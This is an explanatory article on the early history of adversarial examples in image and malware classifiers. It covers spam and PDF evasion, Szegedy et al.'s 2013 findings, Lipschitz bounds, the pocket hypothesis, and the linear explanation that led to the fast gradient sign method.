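# Adversarial examples in neural networks: the founding papers of 2013 to 2016 and the explanations proposed for them

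## Classifiers, gradients and the measurement of small changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would not. In the standard illustration, a neural network labels a photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the same network gives a different label, often with high confidence. The attacker usually finds the change with the same calculus that engineers use to train the model. Researchers reported the effect in deep networks in 2013.

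### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a vector $x$ of 784 values, each from 0 for black to 1 for white, so the picture is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The classifier is a function that maps this vector to a score for each class, and it labels the image with the highest-scoring class. A decision boundary is a surface in this space where two classes tie for the highest score, and an image gets a new label if a change to its pixels moves it across that surface.

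Neural networks usually convert scores into confidences with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give confidences of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give the first class a confidence of more than 99%. The confidences depend only on the gaps between scores, so a confidence of 99% does not guarantee that the image looks like anything in the training data.

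Training also requires a measure of how wrong the network is on an example, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the true class. It is about 0.4 when that confidence is 67% and about 1.4 when it is 24%. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss through the layers. Training repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

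An attack swaps the roles, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set out. Training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \text{loss}(\theta, x, y),$$

adjusting the weights $\theta$ while the image $x$ and its label $y$ stay put. The attacker leaves the weights alone and solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

looking for a perturbation $\delta$, from some set $\Delta$ of acceptably small ones, that raises the loss as far as possible. Backpropagation works here too if one carries it a step further, down to the pixels. It then gives the loss gradient $\nabla_x \text{loss}$: for the small greyscale picture, 784 numbers, each the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel brightens. Together they form the direction in input space in which the loss rises fastest. A single backward pass is enough to compute it.

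How far one can trust that direction depends on the model. A linear classifier with two classes computes one score, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Its decision boundary is flat, and the gradient of the score is the weight vector $w$ at every image, so an attacker who knows which pixels to brighten in one image can brighten the same pixels in any other.

A deep network stacks many layers, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. The most common choice, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units is a linear function of its input until a unit switches between zero and positive, which changes the slope. Mądry and colleagues therefore describe such networks as piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within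 each piece but differs between pieces, so a direction that raises the loss at one image may not raise it at another, or a little further along from the same image.

### How big is a small change?

"Acceptably small" needs a ruler. Two are in common use. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the max norm is its largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. They can disagree about which of two perturbations is the larger. Take one 784-pixel image and, leaving aside pixels that would run past white, change it in two ways:

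| Change | L2 norm | Max norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 added to every pixel | $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ | 0.1 |
| 1.0 added to a single pixel | 1.0 | 1.0 |

One change to a picture might lighten every pixel slightly, and another might turn a single black pixel white. The first can be nearly three times as large as the second in the L2 norm but only a tenth as large in the max norm. A limit on the max norm therefore lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while a limit on the L2 norm also allows large changes to a few pixels.

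The L2 norm also grows with the size of the image. The same shift of 0.1 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, has an L2 norm of about 39, so an L2 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many values the input has. Neither norm measures what people notice. Rotating a picture by a few degrees changes many pixels a great deal but matters little to a viewer, and Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and shifts among the natural perturbations that such norms do not capture.

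Most of the experiments use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, many of which are similar to one another.

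### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. In the Stanford course CS231n's example, an attack on a picture of a cat is targeted if it must produce the label "dog" and untargeted if any label other than "cat" will do. The difference is modest with ten well-separated classes. It matters more on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, as *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out. The security literature uses different terms. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls an attack with a chosen wrong answer "error-specific" and reserves "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.

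In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the loss gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and has to query the model, or train a substitute and hope that examples made for it also fool the original, which is called transfer. Biggio and Roli object that "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance, because anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on. They add an intermediate "gray-box" category for an attacker who knows the type of model and its input features but not the trained parameters. The two older terms are still used. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, has separate headings for white-box and black-box evasion. Evasion is the security term for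 fooling a trained model with an altered input.

The meaning of "adversarial example" has changed. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term for the 2013 work on deep networks, where it meant an image with a small perturbation. By 2018 Goodfellow preferred a broader definition, any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and acknowledged that the field had not agreed on one.

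### Spam filters and malware detectors

By 2013 security researchers had been fooling classifiers on purpose for about a decade. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was naive Bayes, then the standard method, which gives each word a weight based on how much more likely it is to appear in spam than in ordinary mail, and adds up the weights. That makes it a linear classifier. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer knows the weights, won't delete the sales pitch, and may add up to 20 words. The spammer's best plan is to add the words that the filter weights most heavily towards ordinary mail.

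Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. The plain filter missed 94 of the spams before the attack and all 481 after it. They then built a filter that estimates how likely an incoming message is to be a disguised version of another spam. This filter missed 93 spams and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, missing 164 spams against the plain filter's 408, and it relies on the spammer acting exactly as they assumed. When both sides kept adapting, the contest never reached a stable state. Words the spammer relied on in one round stopped counting as evidence of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they counted as evidence of legitimate mail again.

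Spammers cannot normally read a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested attacks that did not need them on two linear filters trained on half a million Hotmail messages. Padding spam with random dictionary words backfired, because real spammers already did this and the filters had learned to treat such words as signs of spam. Words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and adding 150 or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. When the attacker could send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough. This black-box attack first located the filter's decision boundary. Lowd and Meek took one message that passed and one that was blocked, and changed the first towards the second a word at a time until a single word made the difference. They then added each dictionary word in turn to the barely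 blocked message and kept the words that got it through.

All these filters were linear, and some researchers hoped that a nonlinear classifier would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 paper by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov on detecting malicious PDF files with a support vector machine. This classifier places its boundary to leave the widest margin between classes, and in the version they used, the boundary can curve. The most aggressive evasion Šrndić and Laskov could think of succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. They attributed this to the nonlinearity, but they had in effect designed their attack for a linear model.

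Later that year both men were among the authors of the paper that refuted the idea. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, replaced guesswork with the gradient. Their classifier computes a score $g(x)$ that is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, and the attack solves

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

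where $x^0$ is the original file and $d_{\max}$ the most that the attacker may change. It takes a small step down the gradient of $g$, pulls the result back whenever it strays beyond the permitted distance, and repeats until the score stops falling. It doesn't stop at the decision boundary, since a defender could catch a file that has only just crossed by moving the threshold a little.

The features were counts of about 100 structural keywords in each PDF. The attack could only increase these counts, because adding objects to a PDF is easy but removing them tends to break the file. The experiments used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with the detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of the harmless ones. Adding 5 to 10 keywords nearly always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. The nonlinear version was harder to evade, but the attack worked against it too. The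 survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments with the first proof that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable to such attacks.

Neural networks seemed much tougher at first, for a reason that has little to do with security. These were small networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response levels off at both ends. The chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to input $i$ as

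$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g) \sum_k w_k h_k (1-h_k) v_{ki},$$

where $g$ is here the network's output between 0 and 1, $h_k$ is the output of hidden unit $k$, and $v_{ki}$ and $w_k$ are the weights leading into and out of that unit. If the network puts a file at 0.999 malicious, the factor $g(1-g)$ is about 0.001. The surface is almost flat there, and the descent stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues got round this by adding a "mimicry" term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files, which supplies a slope where the network has none. With it the networks gave way as well. They had looked robust because the search was failing.

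The attack also worked without access to the trained model. An attacker who trained a substitute on 100 files, labelled by querying the real detector, did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge.

The same paper includes a small demonstration on MNIST, in which the attack alters a "3" so that the classifier labels it a "7". Biggio and Roli later described this as the first case of adversarial examples against nonlinear learners on handwritten digits, but the 2013 paper reports a linear support vector machine trained on 100 images. The permitted change was large, equal in total to turning about 20 pixels from black to white, and with the mimicry term the result looks like a mixture of the two digits.

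### The dispute over priority

Biggio and Roli complain that much of the later literature dates the field from the deep-network result, which reached a conference in 2014. They write that the start of the field "is not 2014" and trace it to Dalvi and colleagues, whose padded spam they count as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They also cite a 2007 workshop on the subject at the machine-learning conference NIPS. They complain too that deep-learning researchers rediscovered known techniques, including substitute models and gradient attacks in many small steps. The adversary-aware filter of 2004 was a forerunner of training on simulated attacks.

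The two men are defending their own paper, but the dates support their claim about methods. Goodfellow, who worked on the deep-network paper, calls the two discoveries concurrent. He grants that Biggio's group published first in 2013, but adds that an email from 2012 already mentions the deep-network work. The security papers did not have a change that nobody can see. A person still recognizes a message with 20 stray words as spam, but notices the words. Goodfellow (2016) made this distinction in a lecture timeline, which says that Dalvi's group fooled a spam filter, Biggio's fooled neural networks, and the deep-network paper fooled ImageNet classifiers "imperceptibly".

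The deep-network researchers also had a different aim. They wanted to understand what their models had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an input that flips the model's answer. Biggio and Roli argue that this is the wrong test of security, because a real attacker will make the largest change they can to get a confident mistake. They prefer to plot accuracy against the maximum change allowed. Two classifiers that do equally well on clean data may then differ, with one losing accuracy gradually and the other suddenly, and comparing only the average smallest change can hide this difference.

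## 2013: tiny changes that alter a network's answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an accurate image classifier give an answer of their choice by changing a photograph so slightly that a viewer could hardly see the difference. They posted the paper on 21 December 2013 and presented it the following April at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. ICLR (2024) later named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award, for helping to start research on attacks and defences.

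In an interview, Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, Christian Szegedy dates the discovery of the effect to 2011 and says he was too lazy to publish the results for almost two years. Then Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of neural networks. Other contributors dropped out and took their material with them, so the paper ended up mostly about adversarial examples, though its title doesn't mention them.

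### The smoothness assumption

Most machine learning assumes that similar inputs should get similar answers. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) states this as a rule: $x \approx y$ generally implies $f(x) \approx f(y)$, where $f$ is the function the model should learn. Some methods rely on little else, such as kernel machines with a Gaussian kernel, which label a new point mainly by its closeness to training examples. *Representation Learning* (2012) argues that this assumption, called smoothness, is useful but insufficient, because a function of raw pixels may rise and fall in far more places than any training set can cover.

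Researchers hoped that deep networks would generalize even to images that differ greatly, pixel by pixel, from the training images, such as a familiar object seen from a new viewpoint. They took for granted that the networks would handle images very close to the training images. According to Szegedy and colleagues, the usual arguments imply that for every training image $x$ there is a small radius $\varepsilon$ such that the network gives the correct class a high probability at every point $x + r$ with $\|r\| < \varepsilon$.

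Some such radius always exists around an image that a network classifies correctly with confidence, because the network's scores change continuously. The assumption is useful only if the radius is large enough to cover changes that people cannot see, and the 2013 experiments showed that it is often too small.

### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a target label $l$, they posed the problem

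$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $r$ is the perturbation and $f$ gives the network's label. The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. This is a targeted white-box attack. Biggio's group had instead fixed the distance and looked for the most confident mistake within it.

The condition $f(x+r) = l$ is awkward for a gradient method. A label is all or nothing, so until the image crosses the decision boundary a small change to the pixels leaves the label as it was, and there is no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with the loss for the target label, which falls gradually as the network's confidence in that label rises. They then minimized

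$$c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x + r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The constant $c$ is the price of distance. If it is high, the search keeps the perturbation short but may never reach the target label. If it is low, the search reaches the label but goes further than it needs to. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a value of $c$ and start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation supplies the part that comes from the loss.
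3. Take a step with box-constrained L-BFGS. This standard optimization algorithm uses the last few gradients to estimate how the surface curves, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent, and it keeps each pixel within its limits. Repeat from step 2 until the expression stops falling.
4. Check the label. If the network now answers $l$, raise $c$ and look for a shorter perturbation. If it doesn't, lower $c$. Keep the shortest perturbation that worked.

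The paper describes the last step as a search for the minimum $c$ that produces an adversarial example. This looks like a mistake, because lowering $c$ allows longer perturbations. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the aim as finding the $c$ that yields an adversarial example at the minimum distance.

The method would find the closest adversarial example if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no local dips. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so L-BFGS can settle in a local dip and miss a closer adversarial example. The distances in the paper are therefore upper limits on the shortest possible distances.

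### Ostriches and unreadable digits

Szegedy and colleagues attacked three kinds of network. The first was AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The second was QuocNet, which had about a billion parameters and had learned from some 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. Szegedy and colleagues trained a classifier on top of it to decide whether a picture shows a car. The third kind was small networks for classifying MNIST digits. They report finding an adversarial example very close to the original for every image they tried, on every network.

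For AlexNet they took pictures that the network labelled correctly and altered them until it labelled every one "ostrich, Struthio camelus". They chose the published examples at random. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, where distortion means

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2},$$

the root-mean-square change per pixel value. It equals the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so it does not grow with the size of the image. With pixels running from 0 to 1, a distortion of 0.0065 is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. To make the differences visible in print, Szegedy and colleagues magnified them tenfold. Similar changes made the QuocNet classifier miss cars that it had recognized before.

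"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports the average distortion needed to reduce an MNIST model's accuracy on its training images to zero. The L2 column below gives the paper's figures multiplied by $\sqrt{784} = 28$.

| Model | Error on clean test digits | Average distortion | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
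| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Classifier on a 400-unit autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, and here it supplied the features for a simple classifier. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. Szegedy and colleagues set it extremely high in the third model to test whether the attack would still work. It did, but fooling this model took more than twice as much distortion as fooling the first, and the heavy penalty left the model so crude that it misread a fifth of the unaltered digits.

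A change with an L2 norm of 1.6 is slightly smaller than turning three black pixels white, but the attack spreads it over the picture. The MNIST distortions are about ten times as large as those for AlexNet, so the claim that the changes are invisible does not come from MNIST. Three of the six models in the table are linear, with no hidden layers, and the attack still reduced the accuracy of each to zero. The sigmoid networks make far fewer mistakes on clean digits than the linear models, but fooling them takes about as much distortion (0.058 and 0.065) as fooling the least regularized linear model (0.062).

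Random noise of the same size has very little effect. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the digits, a larger distortion than the one that makes either sigmoid network fail, and both networks' error stayed at 0%. When they raised the standard deviation to 1, about 16 times the size of the adversarial changes, the digits became hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a perturbation evidently matters much more than its size.

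Many of the examples also fooled other networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained separately, including some trained on different images.

### How much can a layer amplify a change?

Szegedy and colleagues next asked how a small change at the input could become a large one at the output. Their tool was the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of outputs of the network's last layer, its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ such that

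$$\|\phi(x + r) - \phi(x)\| \le L\,\|r\|$$

for every input $x$ and every perturbation $r$. A network with $L = 5$ can turn a perturbation of length 1 into an output change of length 5 at most.

Each layer has a limit of its own. A layer of rectified linear units computes $\phi_k(x) = \max(0, W_k x + b_k)$, where $W_k$ is the matrix of weights and $b_k$ a vector of constants. Give it two inputs, $x$ and $x + r$. Before rectification its outputs differ by exactly $W_k r$, because the constants cancel. The operator norm $\|W_k\|$, which is the matrix's largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which $W_k$ can stretch any vector, so this difference is no longer than $\|W_k\|\,\|r\|$. Replacing negative numbers with zero can only bring two numbers closer together or leave them as far apart as they were: 3 and −2 are 5 apart before rectification and 3 apart afterwards. Together these facts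 give

$$\|\phi_k(x + r) - \phi_k(x)\| \le \|W_k r\| \le \|W_k\|\,\|r\|.$$

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the limits multiply. For a network of $K$ such layers, $L$ is at most $\|W_1\| \times \|W_2\| \times \dots \times \|W_K\|$. The pooling layers in between keep the largest value in each small patch, and Szegedy and colleagues treat them as never increasing a difference.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. The bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Each is small, but their product, which bounds the amplification across the whole network, is about 790,000.

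This number is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that AlexNet has adversarial examples. The network reaches the bound only if, through all eight layers, the direction that one layer stretches most comes out as the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose that one layer multiplies horizontal differences by 10 and vertical ones by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the two norms is 100, but the two layers together leave all differences unchanged.

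A small bound, in contrast, would guarantee that small perturbations cannot change the label. Suppose that the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin $M$. If a perturbation $r$ moves the scores as a whole by at most $L\|r\|$, the gap between any two of them shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|r\|$, so no perturbation shorter than $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can change the label. With a lead of 10 points and $L = 1$, this rules out every perturbation shorter than about 7. With the same lead and $L = 790{,}000$, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than about 0.000009, far smaller than any in the experiments. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that training should penalize each layer's bound. However, a network with a low Lipschitz constant also has less room to separate the scores of images that really do differ.

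It is still hard to say how loose the AlexNet bound is. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast enough for large networks in general. Its refined method tightens the bound by a factor of up to 8 in some cases, but the bounds for AlexNet stay extremely large, and the paper leaves open whether the true constant is close to them. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a much smaller figure from real photographs: the ratio of output change to input change between pairs of ImageNet pictures was only 0.00732 for AlexNet. The comparison is rough, since both figures depend on how one scales the pixels. The ratio is also only a lower bound on the constant. Two different photographs lie far apart, and the line between them need not run in the steep directions that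 an attacker looks for.

*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a more basic objection. The Lipschitz constant is a global property, the worst case over all possible inputs, while an adversarial example depends on how the network behaves near one particular image. A network's output could change very sharply in some region far from any photograph and only gradually everywhere else.

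The analysis also implies that the learned mappings are continuous, because their Lipschitz constants are finite, although the paper's summary calls them "fairly discontinuous". The experiments showed that the mappings are steep enough that a change too small for people to see can alter the label.

### Pockets

It seems contradictory that a network can classify test images accurately when a tiny change to any of them can produce a mistake. If the altered images look just like ordinary ones, why doesn't the network misclassify ordinary test images as well?

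Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around an image rarely hits but optimization can find. In their account, adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet they are also dense, "much like the rational numbers", so one lies close to virtually every test image.

Between any two real numbers, however close, there is a fraction. But a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction, because the fractions together take up no length on the line. A classifier that failed on exactly the fractions would get a perfect score on any random test, even though every point it got right would have failures arbitrarily close by.

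A neural network cannot fail in exactly this pattern, because its scores are continuous. If the correct class has a clear lead at some input, it stays ahead at all inputs within some distance, so none of them are adversarial examples. A wrong class with a clear lead also stays ahead nearby, so an adversarial example normally sits in a region with some volume, unlike a single fraction on the number line. Taken loosely, the hypothesis is that many small regions of error surround each natural image.

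The noise experiments fit that idea, but they also fit a simpler one, a flat decision boundary with no pockets. If the boundary is at a distance of 1.6 from a digit, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel would almost never reach it. The noise has a total length of about 2.8, but it is spread over 784 dimensions and typically moves the image by only 0.1 along any one direction. A network's resistance to random noise is therefore not evidence that the regions it misclassifies are small or scattered.

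The larger gap is that the hypothesis describes where adversarial examples might lie but doesn't explain why ordinary training should leave such pockets around natural images, or why separately trained networks should share them. The Lipschitz bounds don't explain either point. Szegedy and colleagues say that the bounds are consistent with the blind spots but do not explain why one example fools several networks, and that they do not know how often adversarial examples occur. Goodfellow, one of the paper's seven authors, soon gave up the idea, and his *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* lists "small pockets" among the myths about the subject. Other researchers tested the idea in 2015 and 2016.

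### Single units and random directions

The paper's other finding is about what the units inside a network represent. Researchers often studied a unit by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what those images have in common. Formally, these images maximize $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is now the list of activations in some layer and $e_i$ selects unit $i$. This method is based on the assumption that single units are the natural place to look for meaning.

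Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random vector $v$, which mixes all the units of the layer in random proportions, and repeated the exercise on held-out images. In AlexNet, one unit responded most to white flowers and another to round, spiky flowers. One random direction picked out white dogs, and another picked out dogs with brown heads. On both ImageNet and MNIST, the researchers saw no difference in quality between the image sets found with single units and those found with random directions. They concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

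This evidence is weaker than the evidence for adversarial examples because it relies on people looking at rows of pictures and naming a theme. According to the Carnegie Mellon slides, people are very good at finding themes in random collections. The slides raise the question of how much meaning viewers would find in the same number of images drawn at random. Szegedy and colleagues report no comparison with randomly drawn images.

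### Reactions in 2014

The paper reached a wider public in May 2014 through the technology site Slashdot. In a post titled *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, the user mikejuk called one of the paper's findings "frankly astonishing" and asked what would happen if a self-driving car mistook a pedestrian for clear road. Many readers were less impressed. One wrote that nobody should be surprised when nonlinear classifiers behave nonlinearly, and that most people who worked with neural networks had suspected something of the sort. The same reader asked how large the blind spots are and how densely they fill the space, questions the pocket hypothesis leaves open. Another argued that a car's camera delivers a new image every few milliseconds, so one confusing frame would do no harm.

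Some asked whether the human brain has similar blind spots. Goodfellow later answered that it does not share the networks' blind spots. Adversarial examples tend to fool many models, so if brains made the same mistakes, the altered pictures would be optical illusions to people.

In *On the Claim for the Existence of "Adversarial Examples"*, a position paper for a 2014 conference, Neocleous and Schizas called the claim "premature". The experiments had used only feedforward networks, in which signals pass in one direction, while the brain is full of feedback loops. They saw no reason to think the blind spots were universal without tests on recurrent networks, which have such loops, or a mathematical proof covering every architecture. They expected someone to find a network without the blind spots. They also feared that the result would hold the field back, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's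 criticism of simple neural networks had done in the 1960s.

Neocleous and Schizas set a very high standard by demanding a proof about all networks. Szegedy and colleagues had claimed only to have succeeded on every network they studied. Neocleous and Schizas also quote the paper as saying that such a thing can never occur with smooth classifiers, by definition, a statement missing from the final version. The MNIST results contradict it, because a linear classifier is as smooth as a classifier can be and the attack defeated all three linear classifiers.

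At the Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, one member, David Choi, wondered whether the effect might be a general feature of very high-dimensional spaces. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most points in a class's region would lie near a decision boundary unless the margin between classes were very wide. The slides also suggest that the networks were doing exactly what they were trained to do. Even 10 million images are extremely sparse in so many dimensions, and training a network to be right only at those points does not require it to be smooth between them. Unlike the pocket hypothesis, this explanation at least gives a reason why training would leave errors nearby, though it does not explain why different networks make the same errors.

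The slides suggest trying the attack on a support vector machine, which Biggio's group had done the year before. The suggestion still seemed new, which shows how little the two literatures overlapped. This may help explain why people often mistook the results for a flaw specific to deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which appeared that December, remarks on this misreading and points out that linear classifiers have the same problem.

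## 2014: the linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

If linear classifiers are vulnerable too, neither depth nor nonlinearity can be the whole cause. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, all at Google, started from this point in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that a linear model with thousands of inputs is easy to fool, and that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear models. From this reasoning they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs only one gradient instead of the long search used in the 2013 attack.

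### How small changes add up

The argument begins with the fact that an ordinary image file stores each pixel value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so it discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier should not treat two images differently if they differ by less than this at every pixel. When the classes are well separated, it should therefore give $x$ and $x + \eta$ the same label as long as the max norm of the perturbation $\eta$ is below some $\varepsilon$ small enough for the file format to discard.

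A linear model may not behave this way. Its score for the altered image is

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta,$$

so the perturbation shifts the score by $w \cdot \eta$. This is a sum with one term, $w_i \eta_i$, for each input. The attacker may move every input by up to $\varepsilon$, and moving one input does not limit the others, so each term can be made as large as possible separately. The best plan is to raise an input by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and lower it by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative:

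$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w).$$

(The paper prints $\eta = \text{sign}(w)$ and leaves the factor $\varepsilon$ implied.) Each term then equals $\varepsilon |w_i|$. With $n$ inputs and a mean weight size of $m$, the total shift is

$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

The max norm of the perturbation is $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are, but the shift grows with $n$.

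A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the mean weight size is 0.01, changing every value by 1/255, a single brightness level, in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $0.01 \times 150{,}528 / 255$, or about 5.9. In a two-class model with a logistic output, that is enough to raise the probability of a class from 5% to 95%. If each change has a random sign instead, the terms mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the shift is typically about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.015. The aligned perturbation has nearly 400 times the effect of the random one, although the two are equally large in both the max norm and the L2 norm.

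Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compare the effect to "accidental steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture. The model responds to whatever part of the image lines up with its weights, even if everything else is far stronger. Their calculation assumes that the weights stay the same size as the number of inputs grows, and in 2016 critics disputed that high dimension alone makes a model vulnerable.

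In a 2015 blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Andrej Karpathy works through an example of a linear classifier with ten inputs. Every weight is 1 or −1, and the original input has a score of −3, which gives class 1 a probability of 5%. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight adds 5 to the score and raises the probability to 88%. A change of 0.5 is noticeable when the inputs run from −4 to 5, but with 150,528 inputs and weights of the same size, changing each input by about 0.00003 would also add 5 to the score.

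The effect is just as strong on real images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained logistic regression, a linear two-class model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the clean digits wrong, and 99% wrong when they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. The attack adds a fixed pattern to images of one digit and subtracts it from images of the other. The pattern has no obvious connection, to a person, with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

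Karpathy did something similar with 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Adding a small fraction of a linear classifier's "goldfish" weights to a picture of something else made the classifier label it a goldfish. A classifier trained with little penalty on large weights gave wrong answers with 100% confidence after changes that were almost impossible to see. With a heavy penalty, the weights were smaller and the changes had to be visible to fool the classifier, as the formula $\varepsilon m n$ predicts. However, these classifiers were very poor even on unaltered photographs, and the best was right only about 3.0% of the time.

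### From linear models to networks

A deep network is not linear, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hypothesize that it is close enough to linear for the argument to apply. They base this on the kinds of unit that engineers choose. A rectified linear unit is linear on either side of zero. A maxout unit, which Goodfellow had introduced in 2013, computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest, so it is linear until a different sum becomes the largest. A sigmoid unit learns very slowly on the flat parts of its curve, which had also stalled the gradient attack on malware detectors. Engineers therefore tune sigmoid networks so that most units stay in the steep, nearly straight middle of the curve. In each case the near-linearity makes training easier, and Goodfellow and his colleagues write in their summary, "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb."

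If the network is nearly linear around an image, its loss $J$ should be too, at least over short distances. The usual first-order approximation is

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

The attacker cannot change the first term on the right. The second is a dot product like the one in the linear model, with the loss gradient in place of the weights, so the same reasoning gives the perturbation that raises it most:

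$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

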